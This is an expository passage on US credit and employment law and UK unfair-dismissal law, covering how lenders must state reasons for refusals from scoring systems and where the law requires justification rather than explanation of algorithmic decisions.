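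The regulation's official commentary suggests two ways for a lender to pick the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose a woman gets 10 points for time in her job and 20 for her debt. People who just passed averaged 24 and 30, so compared with them her main shortfall is time in her job. All applicants averaged 16 and 32, so compared with them her main shortfall is debt. Both answers are accurate and comply with the regulation, but they would lead her to do different things before she applied again.

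Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan's *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) criticises statements like these for depending on choices that the applicant never sees. Such statements also assume that she can change one thing at a time. If she changes jobs to raise her income, her time in the job goes back to zero.

The commentary clearly distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. The reasons a lender gives must describe factors it actually considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or defend its use of that factor. It must disclose a reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

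This duty still applies in 2026. Congress put it in the statute, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, cannot abolish it. In 2022 the Bureau warned lenders that they may not use a model so complex that they can't state the specific reasons for a refusal. That warning was only guidance, but it follows fairly directly from the statute, which contains no exception for complicated models.

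### Where the law does require a justification

American employment law can require employers to defend a practice once there is evidence that it may be unfair. As a rule of thumb, regulators look for a group whose success rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If an employer's test passes 60 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of black applicants, the second rate is three-quarters of the first, and the employer may have to show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. Explaining how the test works, however accurately, doesn't show this. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, though rejected applicants can still sue. In November 2025 the Bureau moved to drop the equivalent standard from its lending rules. Refused borrowers would still have a right to the reasons, but fewer grounds for challenging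 them.

Vredenburgh considers this arrangement sensible for jobs, because being rejected by one employer usually matters less than being refused credit, and because patterns reveal discrimination better than an employer's account of a single case. The arrangement does little for someone whose mistreatment isn't part of a pattern.

British law on dismissal applies to individual decisions. An employer that dismisses someone may have to state its reasons in writing, and if the employee claims unfair dismissal, it must prove what its reason was. The tribunal then decides whether the employer acted reasonably in treating that reason as sufficient. An employer can therefore fail either because it cannot prove the reason it acted on or because that reason did not justify the dismissal. A school that dismissed a teacher because of a score like IMPACT's could meet the first requirement by honestly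 giving the score as its reason. It would then have to persuade the tribunal that it was reasonable to dismiss her over a score that nobody at the school could explain.
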